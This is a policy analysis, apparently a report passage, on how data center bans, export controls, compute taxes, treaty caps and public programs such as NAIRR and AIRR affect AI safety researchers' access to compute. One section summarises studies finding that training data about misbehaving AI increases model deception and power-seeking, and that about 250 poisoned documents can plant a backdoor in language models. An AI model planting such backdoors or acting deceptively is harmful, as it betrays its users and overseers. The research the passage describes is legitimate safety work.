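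The security argument is weaker for the restrictions on universities in Brazil or Malaysia, where the bureau worries that buyers will pass chips on to China. Requiring a license for each small order may catch some smugglers, but the Diffusion Rule tried to manage the same risk with annual limits and certificates for small buyers. Smugglers could have abused these limits and certificates by creating many small companies, so returning to the old exception would involve some risk.

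### Export controls and construction bans compared

Restrictions on computing power can leave large gaps, as US export controls did. The United States restricted direct sales to China in 2022, but it did not cover Chinese companies' purchases abroad until 2023 or large overseas rentals until 2026. A ban on building data centers would be easier to enforce in one respect, because inspectors can spot a half-built data center more easily than a smuggled server. But companies could still rent computing power in countries that keep building, unless the ban came with controls like those in the federal moratorium bill.

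The experience of Chinese laboratories is a poor guide to how a worldwide freeze would affect the leading laboratories. The Chinese laboratories could copy methods from better-equipped competitors and train on the answers of those competitors' models. Under a worldwide freeze, no leading laboratory could rely on an unrestricted rival to run the compute-intensive experiments first. Algorithms would still improve, but probably more slowly than the Chinese laboratories' progress suggests.

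Export controls can lower prices, because chips that Chinese companies can't use become available to everyone else, including American universities. A moratorium on data center construction, however, reduces the total number of chips that data centers can run. The fall in rents in November after the remote-access rule therefore doesn't show that small buyers would be safe under a moratorium.

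## Public and donated compute for researchers

Allocation programs give researchers compute free or below the market price. They could protect most outside safety researchers from a shortage at modest cost, because a typical project needs only a few chips. But as of late 2026, the programs that are running have long queues or depend on chips that companies donate, and others have been planned but are not operating. The programs are also much too small to help the startups and other businesses that would lose compute in a shortage.

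### From application to first experiment

The main American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and federal agencies, universities and companies supply the compute. Applicants submit a form and a three-page description of their project, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by Granted, which sells grant-writing help. A start-up allocation lasts about three months, long enough to find out whether the code runs and the idea is feasible. A full research allocation lasts about a year.

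NAIRR reviews requests for full allocations monthly. Applicants who submit by the 15th get a decision by the end of the following month, so the wait can be six to eleven weeks. Start-up requests take about two weeks, according to Granted's directory of programs.

Researchers at American universities, nonprofits and public agencies can apply, as can small companies with federal grants. Graduate students need a letter from an advisor. Everyone needs an institutional email address, which excludes researchers with no affiliation. Users must also publish their results, which could be awkward for a team that finds a new way around a model's safeguards and wants to give developers time to fix the flaw.

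The British equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and worked as follows:

1. Each team asked for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over 6 or 12 months. The leader of an academic project had to hold a post at lecturer level or equivalent.
2. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, checked that each team was eligible.
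3. The applicants reviewed up to five proposals each, from a separate pool so that their scores couldn't affect their own ranking. UKRI rejected the proposal of anyone who failed to do the reviews.
4. UKRI sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority, and a partial lottery could decide which projects in the middle tier got the remaining hours.

Applications closed on July 17, and projects could start on August 24 at the earliest. The budget was enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Reviewers gave credit for previous use of GPUs, which favors experienced teams. The government can pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

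The award covered compute but not salaries, which academics had to fund from other sources. A small company running a feasibility study had to pay at least 30 percent of the project's total cost.

AIRR's Gateway route is easier for newcomers. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to a copy of the official notice on Startup Networks. That is enough to run four or five chips continuously, about what a typical academic project uses. If Isambard-AI's chips are as fast as H100s, the reinforcement learning experiment costed earlier would take about 8,400 GPU-hours and just fit, provided it worked the first time. A team that needed 25,000 GPU-hours after a few failed runs would exceed Gateway's limit but fall short of the open access call's 50,000-hour minimum. UKRI's earlier Innovator route had the same minimum.

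### The American programs

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. These totals exclude requests that NAIRR turned down, so they don't measure unmet demand.

Granted puts the program's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations per second. If this figure is for 16-bit calculations, it equals the combined peak speed of about 3,800 H100s.

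In September 2026, NSF made the NAIRR pilot a permanent program, awarding the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years. The award pays for a single application portal, training and user support. It can't pay for infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR has a permanent staff but still depends on its partners for chips. NSF is also offering roughly $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, whose members must supply their own compute.

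*Granted* argues that a shortage of GPUs was never NAIRR's main problem. A researcher at a small regional university didn't know where to apply, had nobody to ask when a job failed and couldn't be sure the program would last. This fits the survey evidence that researchers value skilled people more than hardware. But user support can't replace donated chips if NAIRR's partners want them back during a shortage.

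A few NAIRR users get far more computing power than the typical academic. Nvidia lends teams at least four of its DGX servers, each with eight chips, for at least a month, which provides at least about 23,000 GPU-hours. Selected teams can also use thousands of GB200 chips through the NSF computing facility led by the University of Texas at Austin.

The U.S. Department of Energy has a supercomputer, Perlmutter, with more than 7,000 A100 GPUs. Applications for a year's allocation typically open in August and close in early October, according to Granted's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*. A team that had an idea in November would have to wait most of a year to apply through that route.

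New York's Empire AI, a $500 million consortium of public and private universities, owns its machines. The newest, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026). Beta has 11 times the training capacity of its predecessor, Alpha, which supported more than 130 projects. More than 300 projects were waiting for Beta when it opened. The average project should still get more compute than before, unless the larger machine leads teams to plan much bigger experiments.

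California has not built CalCompute, the public computing cluster called for in its 2025 AI safety law, Senate Bill 53. The cluster would support AI research and safety testing, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A Senate analysis posted by California Compute describes it as a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own expert staff. But the state left CalCompute out of its budget after a review in May. An independent community group then organized the planning consortium itself, with the state's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The consortium expects to report by January 1.

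In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended building CalCompute as a publicly owned machine that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems. A surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organizations would fund it. The surcharge could raise very little, because legislators dropped compulsory audits from Senate Bill 53 to satisfy its opponents. Developers can avoid it by forgoing outside verification, unless a later law requires them to get it.

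### Britain, Europe and India

Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in April 2026, and AIRR's other supercomputer, Dawn in Cambridge, had about 1,024 Intel chips. Neither had grown since July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the technology minister (Narayan, 2026). If every chip in Isambard-AI ran continuously for a year, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours.

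About 1,000 projects used the Isambard-AI supercomputer in its first year, and every call for applications drew more requests than it could satisfy, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. A government-commissioned evaluation of the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) found that it had enough capacity in its initial period, when 43 universities ran 414 projects on it, but also found signs that capacity was starting to limit demand (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

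Much of the new demand comes from companies. In three months, the British government's venture fund for AI startups received more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months at full capacity to supply that much. Each startup the fund backs can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. When the fund doubled its compute for startups in June, academics stood to lose time on Isambard-AI unless the government found the extra hours elsewhere.

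Salmon also reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that British users need 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year. This is hard to believe, because it would require about 4 million H100s running around the clock, more than twice as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national programs meet 15 percent of the country's demand, but AIRR's roughly 6,500 chips could not supply 15 percent of that total.

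The European Union's AI Factories combine public supercomputers with technical help for startups and researchers. One of the next machines is LUMI-AI in Finland. In September 2026, EuroHPC, which buys the EU's supercomputers, chose the French company Bull to lead the €387 million contract (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The decision came too late to help anyone during that year's shortage.

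India subsidizes GPU rentals from private cloud companies instead of building all the computing capacity itself. By late 2025, its government had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs, which approved users could rent for an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each.

### How far the capacity would go

AIRR and NAIRR together have the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s, or 0.6 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even with India's 38,000 chips, generously counting each as an H100, the total is still less than 3 percent.

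Britain plans to spend up to £2 billion on public compute, which includes making AIRR 20 times as large by 2030. Even then, AIRR would have the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s, roughly 7 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Public programs couldn't make up for a shortage across the whole market. Outside the five largest laboratories, the world was using the equivalent of about 6 to 10 million H100s at the end of 2025. If a restriction removed 15 percent of that, as in the earlier example, the loss would be about 100 times the capacity of AIRR and NAIRR.

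Protecting safety research would take far less. Suppose 1,000 outside teams each needed about 11,800 GPU-hours a year, enough to run four chips for the length of a median academic project. Together they would use 11.8 million GPU-hours, a quarter of Isambard-AI's maximum annual output. Renting that much at the one-year contract price of March 2026 would cost about $28 million. Some teams would need much more, but a government that wanted to keep outside safety research going through a shortage could afford it. It would be harder to decide to give safety researchers priority over startups and researchers in medicine and materials science, who want the same chips.

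### Safety research on public machines

The programs' published totals don't separate safety research from other work. NAIRR lists AI interpretability, security and trust among its goals. The UK's open access call doesn't list safety among its priority areas, which include medical research, fusion energy and quantum technology. A safety team could still apply under the broad area of AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms and software, but it would have to present its work as fitting that area.

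Two of the ten Isambard-AI projects that the University of Bristol featured are about AI safety, and they show what researchers can learn with more than a few chips. The university probably picked the ten for variety, so a fifth isn't a reliable estimate of safety's share of the machine's time.

In one project, Geodesic Research and the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave badly. They trained language models from scratch so that they could control all of the training data. Fine-tuning an existing model would not have answered the question, because it would already have been trained on many stories about AI. Some models were trained on invented news, research articles and fiction in which AI behaved badly, and others on invented material in which it behaved well. The first group showed more deception and power-seeking, and the second showed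 less. Positive examples had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1 percent of the training data.

The other project, by the institute with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much malicious text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker can trigger later. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The team had to train models of many sizes to find this out, which is difficult on a four-GPU machine.

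The AI Security Institute took part in both projects, so they are weak evidence of how an unconnected university group would fare. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers launched in 2025 with £15 million. Grants can reach £1 million, and Amazon's cloud division also offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Unlike AIRR's open access call, the Alignment Project can pay for people as well as computing. Safety researchers can also turn to the Center for AI Safety's free cluster, where they don't have to compete with drug discovery or fusion research.

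### When the donor is the company under study

NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). A researcher studying the safety of OpenAI's models could therefore depend on resources that OpenAI donates.

Researchers who rely on donated compute have some protection from donor pressure. Applications go through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and the program's openness rule makes it harder for a donor to keep an embarrassing result private. NAIRR also has enough partners that it could survive losing one. But donors still decide what to offer and whether to renew it. OpenAI's credits for safety researchers, for example, work only with its public models. Researchers may also avoid topics that could annoy a company whose help they will need again. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody records the projects researchers decide not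 to propose.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, has signed a memorandum with the University of Oxford about supporting a new AI research lab (Sencicle 2026, *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford*). The two will also work together on optimizing software. Better software for its chips would help AMD compete with Nvidia, but AMD has little reason to care whether the lab finds flaws in other companies' models. The lab risks writing code that is hard to move to other hardware.

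California's proposed surcharge would avoid part of this problem, since AI developers would pay for the public machine without choosing who used it. But the state has its own ties to the companies. It negotiated a 50 percent discount on Anthropic's Claude for its agencies, according to StateScoop. If researchers on a state-owned machine found a serious problem in Claude, the state would have sponsored the test while also being a customer of the company.

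### Dollars, hours and machines

When compute is scarce, the form of support can matter as much as its size. The table shows what happens to a researcher when the price of a GPU-hour rises from $1.70 to $2.35 and when providers have no chips left. The price rise is the one seen in one-year H100 contracts between October 2025 and March 2026.

| Form of support | Price rises from $1.70 to $2.35 | No chips left to rent |
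|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits worth a fixed sum | 28 percent fewer GPU-hours | Credits are useless until chips become available |
| A percentage discount on rented chips | 28 percent fewer GPU-hours for a researcher with a fixed budget | The discount is useless too |
| A fixed number of GPU-hours | The same number of hours, at the sponsor's expense | Depends on whether the sponsor has reserved the chips |
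| Time on a publicly owned machine | No change at first | No change, though more people may apply |

AIRR's July 2026 *Cloud access call* offered small companies up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project. Because the credits were set in pounds, the companies bore the risk of higher prices. AMD's offer to Oxford is also set in pounds, but the company said only that it would explore providing up to £5 million of compute.

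The neocloud Voltage Park instead gave NAIRR a fixed amount of computing time, one million GPU-hours on H100s, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. Renting that much time would have cost $1.7 million at the October 2025 price and $2.35 million at the March 2026 price. Researchers would get the same amount of time at the higher price, but Voltage Park would give up another $650,000 in possible income.

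Donated compute is less dependable during a shortage, when researchers need it most. A cloud company with idle chips can give time away at little cost, but in a shortage it could sell that time to paying customers. The company will probably honor its existing commitments, but it has a good reason to make the next donation smaller. An award in GPU-hours therefore protects a researcher during the current project but doesn't guarantee another award.

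Public ownership protects researchers for longer, but the machines fall behind newer ones. In November 2025, Isambard-AI was the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world and Dawn was 92nd. A year later they were 15th and 117th, according to Salmon. Many safety experiments would still run on them just as well, but the owner will find it harder to replace or expand them at the higher server prices of late 2026.

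The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that hardware costs and the number of researchers who need computing are both growing faster than public investment. Britain's twentyfold expansion is especially vulnerable to rising hardware costs because the government has to buy most of the hardware in the next few years.

Renting more capacity would expose the public program to the market's problems. In November 2025, AIRR's managers began looking for a cloud provider to supplement their two supercomputers, according to a procurement notice on Find a Tender (2025). A long fixed-price contract would still protect researchers from price rises while it lasted. If the managers instead paid the going rate, the next price rise would reduce how much compute they could offer.

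### What has delayed public machines

Money and politics have delayed public computing projects more clearly than construction bans have. California dropped CalCompute from its budget. In Britain, the Labour government and its predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had set aside the money for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

Empire AI is the best test of a ban's effect, because its permanent home is in a state with a moratorium. The building will house the consortium's third machine. In August, the University at Buffalo expected it to be complete by the end of 2027. By the groundbreaking on November 19, the expected opening had moved to late summer 2028, according to the university's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). The reason is unclear, though some of the difference may be the time between finishing the building and getting the computers running.

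New York's moratorium is an unlikely cause, because it applies to data centers of at least 50 megawatts, while Empire AI's building will provide up to 15, according to Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026). Governor Hochul, who imposed the moratorium, led the building's groundbreaking. The size limit lets her stop large commercial campuses while supporting an academic machine with several thousand chips, although Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* describes the two positions as contradictory.

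A stricter ban, like the one in Santa Fe County, could stop the same building. The federal bill probably wouldn't cover the building at up to 15 megawatts, but adding a little over 5 megawatts later would take it past the bill's size threshold.

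## Which restrictions preserve research access

The details of a restriction matter to researchers because one data center ban can spare an academic machine that another would block. Sastry and Heim (2024) warned that poorly scoped controls on compute could centralize power. Useful points of comparison between designs are what each one limits, who pays for it, how much it slows the leading laboratories and how it affects outside researchers.

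### Limiting supply and limiting use

A construction ban limits the total supply of compute, so everyone who rents chips pays more. A cap on what the largest developers may do with their chips might instead leave more chips for everyone else.

In the earlier elasticity example, removing 10 of 100 units of supply left everyone outside the laboratories with about 51 units instead of 60. Suppose instead that supply stays at 100, but a cap makes the laboratories demand 10 fewer units at any price. The price falls by about 15 percent. The laboratories end up with about 31 units instead of 40, and everyone else with about 69.

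This only works if the laboratories give up chips. If they find other uses for them, people who rent chips gain nothing.

### Bans on large construction

The federal moratorium bill has no exemption for research, and some local bans have targeted research machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Michigan township combats nuclear weapons data center*, a Michigan township banned new electrical infrastructure to stop a 220,000-square-foot data center backed by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Duke University is also building a research data center, which some residents doubt will be environmentally safe, according to GovTech's *North Carolinians Question Duke University's Planned Data Center* (2026).

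Companies can often respond to opposition by moving. The AI Now Institute describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. Universities usually have fewer sites to choose from.

A size threshold avoids much of this harm, as New York's does for Empire AI. It also lets smaller cloud companies keep building.

A size threshold protects researchers who own their machines, but not those who rent them. If AI laboratories can't build large campuses, they will look for space in smaller data centers, and one of their ordinary rental deals could fill a 50-megawatt site. Small customers, including these researchers, would then compete with the laboratories for the same chips.

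Developers can also avoid needing an exemption by splitting projects. Four 49-megawatt sites would provide almost as much power as one 200-megawatt site. Splitting works better for chips that serve users than for large training runs, which need fast links between chips, so a threshold might slow training more than it reduces total capacity. Regulators could count linked sites as one, as the November export rule does, but they would need to know what software runs in each building.

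Exceptions for individual projects are another weakness, because developers who can afford lobbyists and lawyers are better placed to win them than a university department is. New York's data center ban, for example, spared one very large project, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*.

A temporary ban could still help researchers if officials used the time to write better permit rules. Jackson and Bernard (2026) note in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* that many local governments intend to use their pauses to study data centers and develop guidelines. Those guidelines could reserve a share of compute for research.

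### Permits with reserved capacity

The AI Now Institute would prefer to prohibit data centers on federal land altogether. If that isn't possible, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for Congress to go further than a reserved share and require that public research institutions own and operate all data centers there and use them for public research.

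The machines would support scientific computing and AI research outside the "bigger is better" approach. Researchers could not use them for weapons, fossil fuel extraction, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. The machines would also have to run on new renewable energy at all hours, without gas, nuclear power or diesel backup generators.

Researchers would get entire machines under this plan, but Congress would have to provide the money that private developers would otherwise have spent. The energy rules could also delay construction. A safety team that wanted to study large commercial-style models might have trouble showing that its work belonged in a program for alternatives to them. The plan would do little to slow the leading laboratories, because they could keep building on private land.

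Reserving a small share of a private data center could supply many outside safety teams. One percent of Anthropic's planned 1.6-gigawatt campus in Texas would be 16 megawatts, enough for about 7,700 chips at the power use implied by the largest rental deals. Running all year, those chips would supply about 67 million GPU-hours, more than five times what 1,000 outside safety teams would need under the earlier assumptions. The developer would bear the cost or pass it on to commercial customers, who would have 1 percent less capacity to rent.

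The reservation would need to be enforced with a penalty. Many of the public-benefit conditions in the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, were not legally binding, and officials rolled them back during implementation. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* contrasts them with a rule against joint research with certain foreign organizations, under which a company that breaks the rule may have to return all its federal money. A data center permit could similarly let the state collect the market value of any hours the operator failed to provide.

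States could also reward developers for providing research compute. Pennsylvania's governor has proposed faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated state support for developers that meet standards on energy, labor and community benefits, and research compute could be one of those benefits. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, objects that such voluntary standards can easily become mandatory, and that officials don't know enough to prescribe how developers should build.

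Depp would rather weed out speculative projects by requiring collateral, construction milestones and deposits that developers lose if they make no progress. This would free up places in the grid connection queue, but it favors well-funded builders and doesn't directly help researchers.

Reserved chips also can't give researchers access to closed models, which requires a separate rule. In Asterisk, Purser suggests that Congress fund an AI safety institute with authority to conduct mandatory evaluations of frontier models. Another option is the law Amodei wants on embedded evaluators. Either could accompany any of these designs, but a few official evaluators can't replace a wide range of independent researchers.

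### Taxes on compute

Schneier and Sanders favor a tax on AI computation that would give the public a share of the profits and make companies pay more of the environmental costs. They don't give a rate or propose spending the proceeds on research access, though they also support Public AI, meaning AI developed under public control.

In August 2026, the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee proposed taxing the gross receipts of American data center operators at a "low single-digit rate". Their *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would exempt small corporate computing departments and small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers. The largest operators could not avoid the tax by using their data centers themselves instead of renting them out, because the government would calculate a minimum level of receipts from their costs.

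Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two other Democratic bills. Representative Salinas's bill would tax data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Representative Casar's would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment.

A tax's effect on universities depends on what is taxed. A campus cluster that sells nothing would have no gross receipts, so it would probably owe nothing under the Senate staff's plan. Under Salinas's bill, a cluster of 1,100 GPUs drawing 2.2 megawatts would owe up to about $193,000 a year, unless the bill exempts universities. A token tax could make testing commercial models more expensive. A tax on owning chips would also affect universities, because they own most of the chips they use.

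None of these plans makes research access the main use of the money. Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's top Democrat, wants to prioritize people harmed by AI's economic effects, though the staff have asked for comments on how to spend the revenue. Salinas lists public lands, affordable housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure. Casar would create jobs programs.

A small share of the revenue from Salinas's tax would be enough to protect outside safety research. She expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. Renting chips for 1,000 teams would cost $28 million, less than 2 percent of that amount.

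A low tax would hardly slow the leading laboratories. If operators passed on a 2 percent tax in full, a laboratory with a price elasticity of demand of 0.2 would buy 0.4 percent less compute. The tax would add about $800 to the cost of the earlier example project, which rents eight H100s for 90 days. During a shortage, operators might have to absorb some of the tax, because they already charge about as much as customers will pay.

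A tax high enough to slow the laboratories noticeably would hurt small buyers about as much as the 40 percent cut in supply in the earlier example. But the government would collect the extra money, rather than the companies that own the chips, and could give some of it back to researchers.

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares compute taxes to tariffs and argues that they reduce economic output. This objection is strong if the only goal is to raise money, but weaker if the goal is to slow AI, because the tax is then meant to reduce AI output.

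### Caps on training runs

A treaty could limit the largest training runs and leave smaller ones alone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, would bar countries from developing AI systems above one compute threshold and require regulation above another.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, has published a more detailed draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

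- Training runs below 10²² operations need no approval.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Runs above 10²⁴ operations are prohibited.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility.

Further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10²³ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

The table shows how these limits apply to some of the research projects discussed earlier and to two open-weight models. The estimates for the research projects use the earlier formula, and the model trained from scratch is assumed to process 300 billion tokens.

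| Training run | Operations | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed |
| Reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model | 9 × 10²¹ | No approval needed, but close to the limit |
| A 7-billion-parameter model from scratch | 1.3 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
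| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Most outside safety experiments would therefore stay below the limits on training. But a university that wanted to train a 7-billion-parameter model would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, even though the computing might cost only about $30,000.

The limit on hardware would affect more researchers. MIRI describes 16 H100s as roughly the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. A single server with eight B200s would exceed the limit, because each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. Harvard's Kempner Institute would need a monitored facility. Researchers could still run existing models there, but would have to accept inspections and possibly move their machines.

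The treaty would also restrict some research regardless of how much compute it uses. Scher and colleagues argue that this is necessary because better algorithms would otherwise erode the limits. They assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model that would have required about nine times as much compute at the start.

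The restricted topics would include ways to train general-purpose models with far less compute and ways to spread training across many locations. Both are especially useful to researchers with few chips. A university group that greatly reduced the compute needed to train models would help other universities, but it would also make the treaty harder to enforce.

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for specialized runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. In another version, Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the governing council. Under either version, a small team could wait a long time for permission.

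Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower rule. It would cover only training runs that exceed a size threshold and aim to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or develop technologies such as engineered pathogens. A large run for climate science would be exempt. But a general-purpose model might learn to automate AI research whatever its developer's stated aim.

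If countries enforced MIRI's treaty, it would slow frontier AI development far more than a size threshold for data centers would. It would also stop the release of new open-weight models above the treaty's limit. But outside researchers would no longer fall further behind with every new closed model, and they could spend years studying the open models that already exist.

### What capped laboratories would do with their chips

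A cap on the size of each run would not necessarily free any chips, because a laboratory could use them to run more experiments instead. Some proposals therefore limit the total share of compute that goes to making models more capable.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates how a laboratory might respond. Its figures are examples rather than measurements of a real company, and they add up to slightly less than 100 percent because of rounding and small overlaps.

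| Use of the laboratory's compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example the laboratory keeps all its chips. It has 2.7 times as much compute for customers, which should lower API prices or relax usage limits. This would help researchers who test commercial models but not those who need their own chips.

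Some chips might become available later. Serving more customers eventually means lower prices, so some of a laboratory's chips might no longer earn enough to cover their rent. The laboratory could sublet those chips or let its contracts expire. But because laboratories have long contracts, a cap might not free many chips for years.

There is little direct evidence on whether a restricted laboratory would release computing capacity. Anthropic continued its research and development while it postponed pretraining, so its delay is not evidence that one would. SpaceX did rent out a whole data center that its own laboratory, xAI, could have used, but it rented it to Anthropic, another leading laboratory. If a cap applied to every leading laboratory, rivals would have less reason to rent so many chips.

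Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid AI progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. The estimate is rough and depends on companies reporting honestly how they use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outside auditors need to check those reports, since a company could otherwise hide forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

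Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI development. They exempt serving outside customers, partly because it spreads power and lets more people learn what the models can do.

A cap could do more for outside researchers if laboratories also had to share their compute or research results. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that laboratories use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. They would have to publish the code and results of that safety research, with limited exceptions, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

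The AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety requirement at about 5 percent. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been equivalent to 87,000 H100s, almost nine times the combined capacity of the main American and British research programs. OpenAI could have met the requirement without donating any chips, by doing the safety research itself and publishing it. Outsiders would get results from models they can't access, but OpenAI would still choose the research questions.

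### Exemptions for small buyers abroad

An exemption for small orders, like the one in the unenforced Diffusion Rule, means regulators don't have to decide who counts as a researcher. But that rule's limit was about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, so smugglers could gather 100,000 chips in a year with only about 60 shell companies.

A university exemption would make that kind of abuse harder, because a new shell company can't easily pose as an established university. But it would exclude researchers without an institution, and a real university could still let a company use its chips. Combining the two approaches would reduce these problems by setting a low limit for any buyer and a higher one for accredited institutions that agree to inspections.

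### When wider access speeds up AI

Protecting researchers' access to compute can work against a restriction meant to slow AI. A public program might fund research that finds a better training method, and the leading laboratories could then use that method on far more chips than the researchers had. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed for training about sevenfold. The number of chips that outside researchers receive is therefore a poor measure of how much they might speed up progress.

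The risk that research access will advance capabilities is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but a weak reason to deny access altogether. Tests of safeguards and studies of planted flaws are less likely to produce better training methods than research on efficiency. Some results will help with both safety and capabilities, and reviewers can't always predict which. The AI Futures Project addresses this risk by starting with a requirement so small that it would do little harm even if laboratories used all the computing power it covers for capabilities.

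### The designs side by side

The words in parentheses show what each judgment is based on. "Direct" means evidence from the same kind of rule, "analogy" means evidence from a similar situation, and "reasoning" includes forecasts and mathematical models.

| Design | What it limits | Who bears the cost | Effect on the frontier | Effect on outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all large construction | Total supply | Mostly small renters (analogy) | Small in the first year, larger later (reasoning) | Renters lose chips, and some research machines can't be built (analogy) |
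| Ban above a size threshold | Supply from large sites | Large builders, then renters (reasoning) | Weaker if firms split projects (reasoning) | Academic machines can go ahead (direct), but renters still pay more (reasoning) |
| Permits with reserved capacity | Private share of new supply | Developers and their customers (reasoning) | Very small (reasoning) | Large gain if the condition is binding (analogy) |
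| Low tax that funds research | Nothing directly | Operators and their customers (reasoning) | Very small (reasoning) | Gain if the law sets money aside (reasoning) |
| Treaty cap on training runs | Largest runs and some research | Mostly frontier laboratories (reasoning) | Large if countries enforce it (reasoning) | Small experiments continue, with inspections for larger clusters (reasoning) |
| Cap on capabilities research | How laboratories use chips | Frontier laboratories (reasoning) | About a year's delay (reasoning) | Cheaper API access, but perhaps no extra chips (reasoning) |
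| Export licenses with small-buyer exemptions | Large foreign purchases | Large buyers abroad (reasoning) | Could slow some foreign laboratories (analogy) | Most universities could keep buying chips (reasoning) |

Congress could combine these designs by banning construction but exempting public research machines and reserving GPU-hours for researchers who rent. If a long freeze raised prices by 130 percent, as in the earlier example of a 40 percent cut in supply, renting chips for 1,000 safety teams would cost about $64 million a year instead of $28 million. Congress would need to reserve the chips before the freeze began, because in spring 2026 even buyers with money often found nothing to rent.
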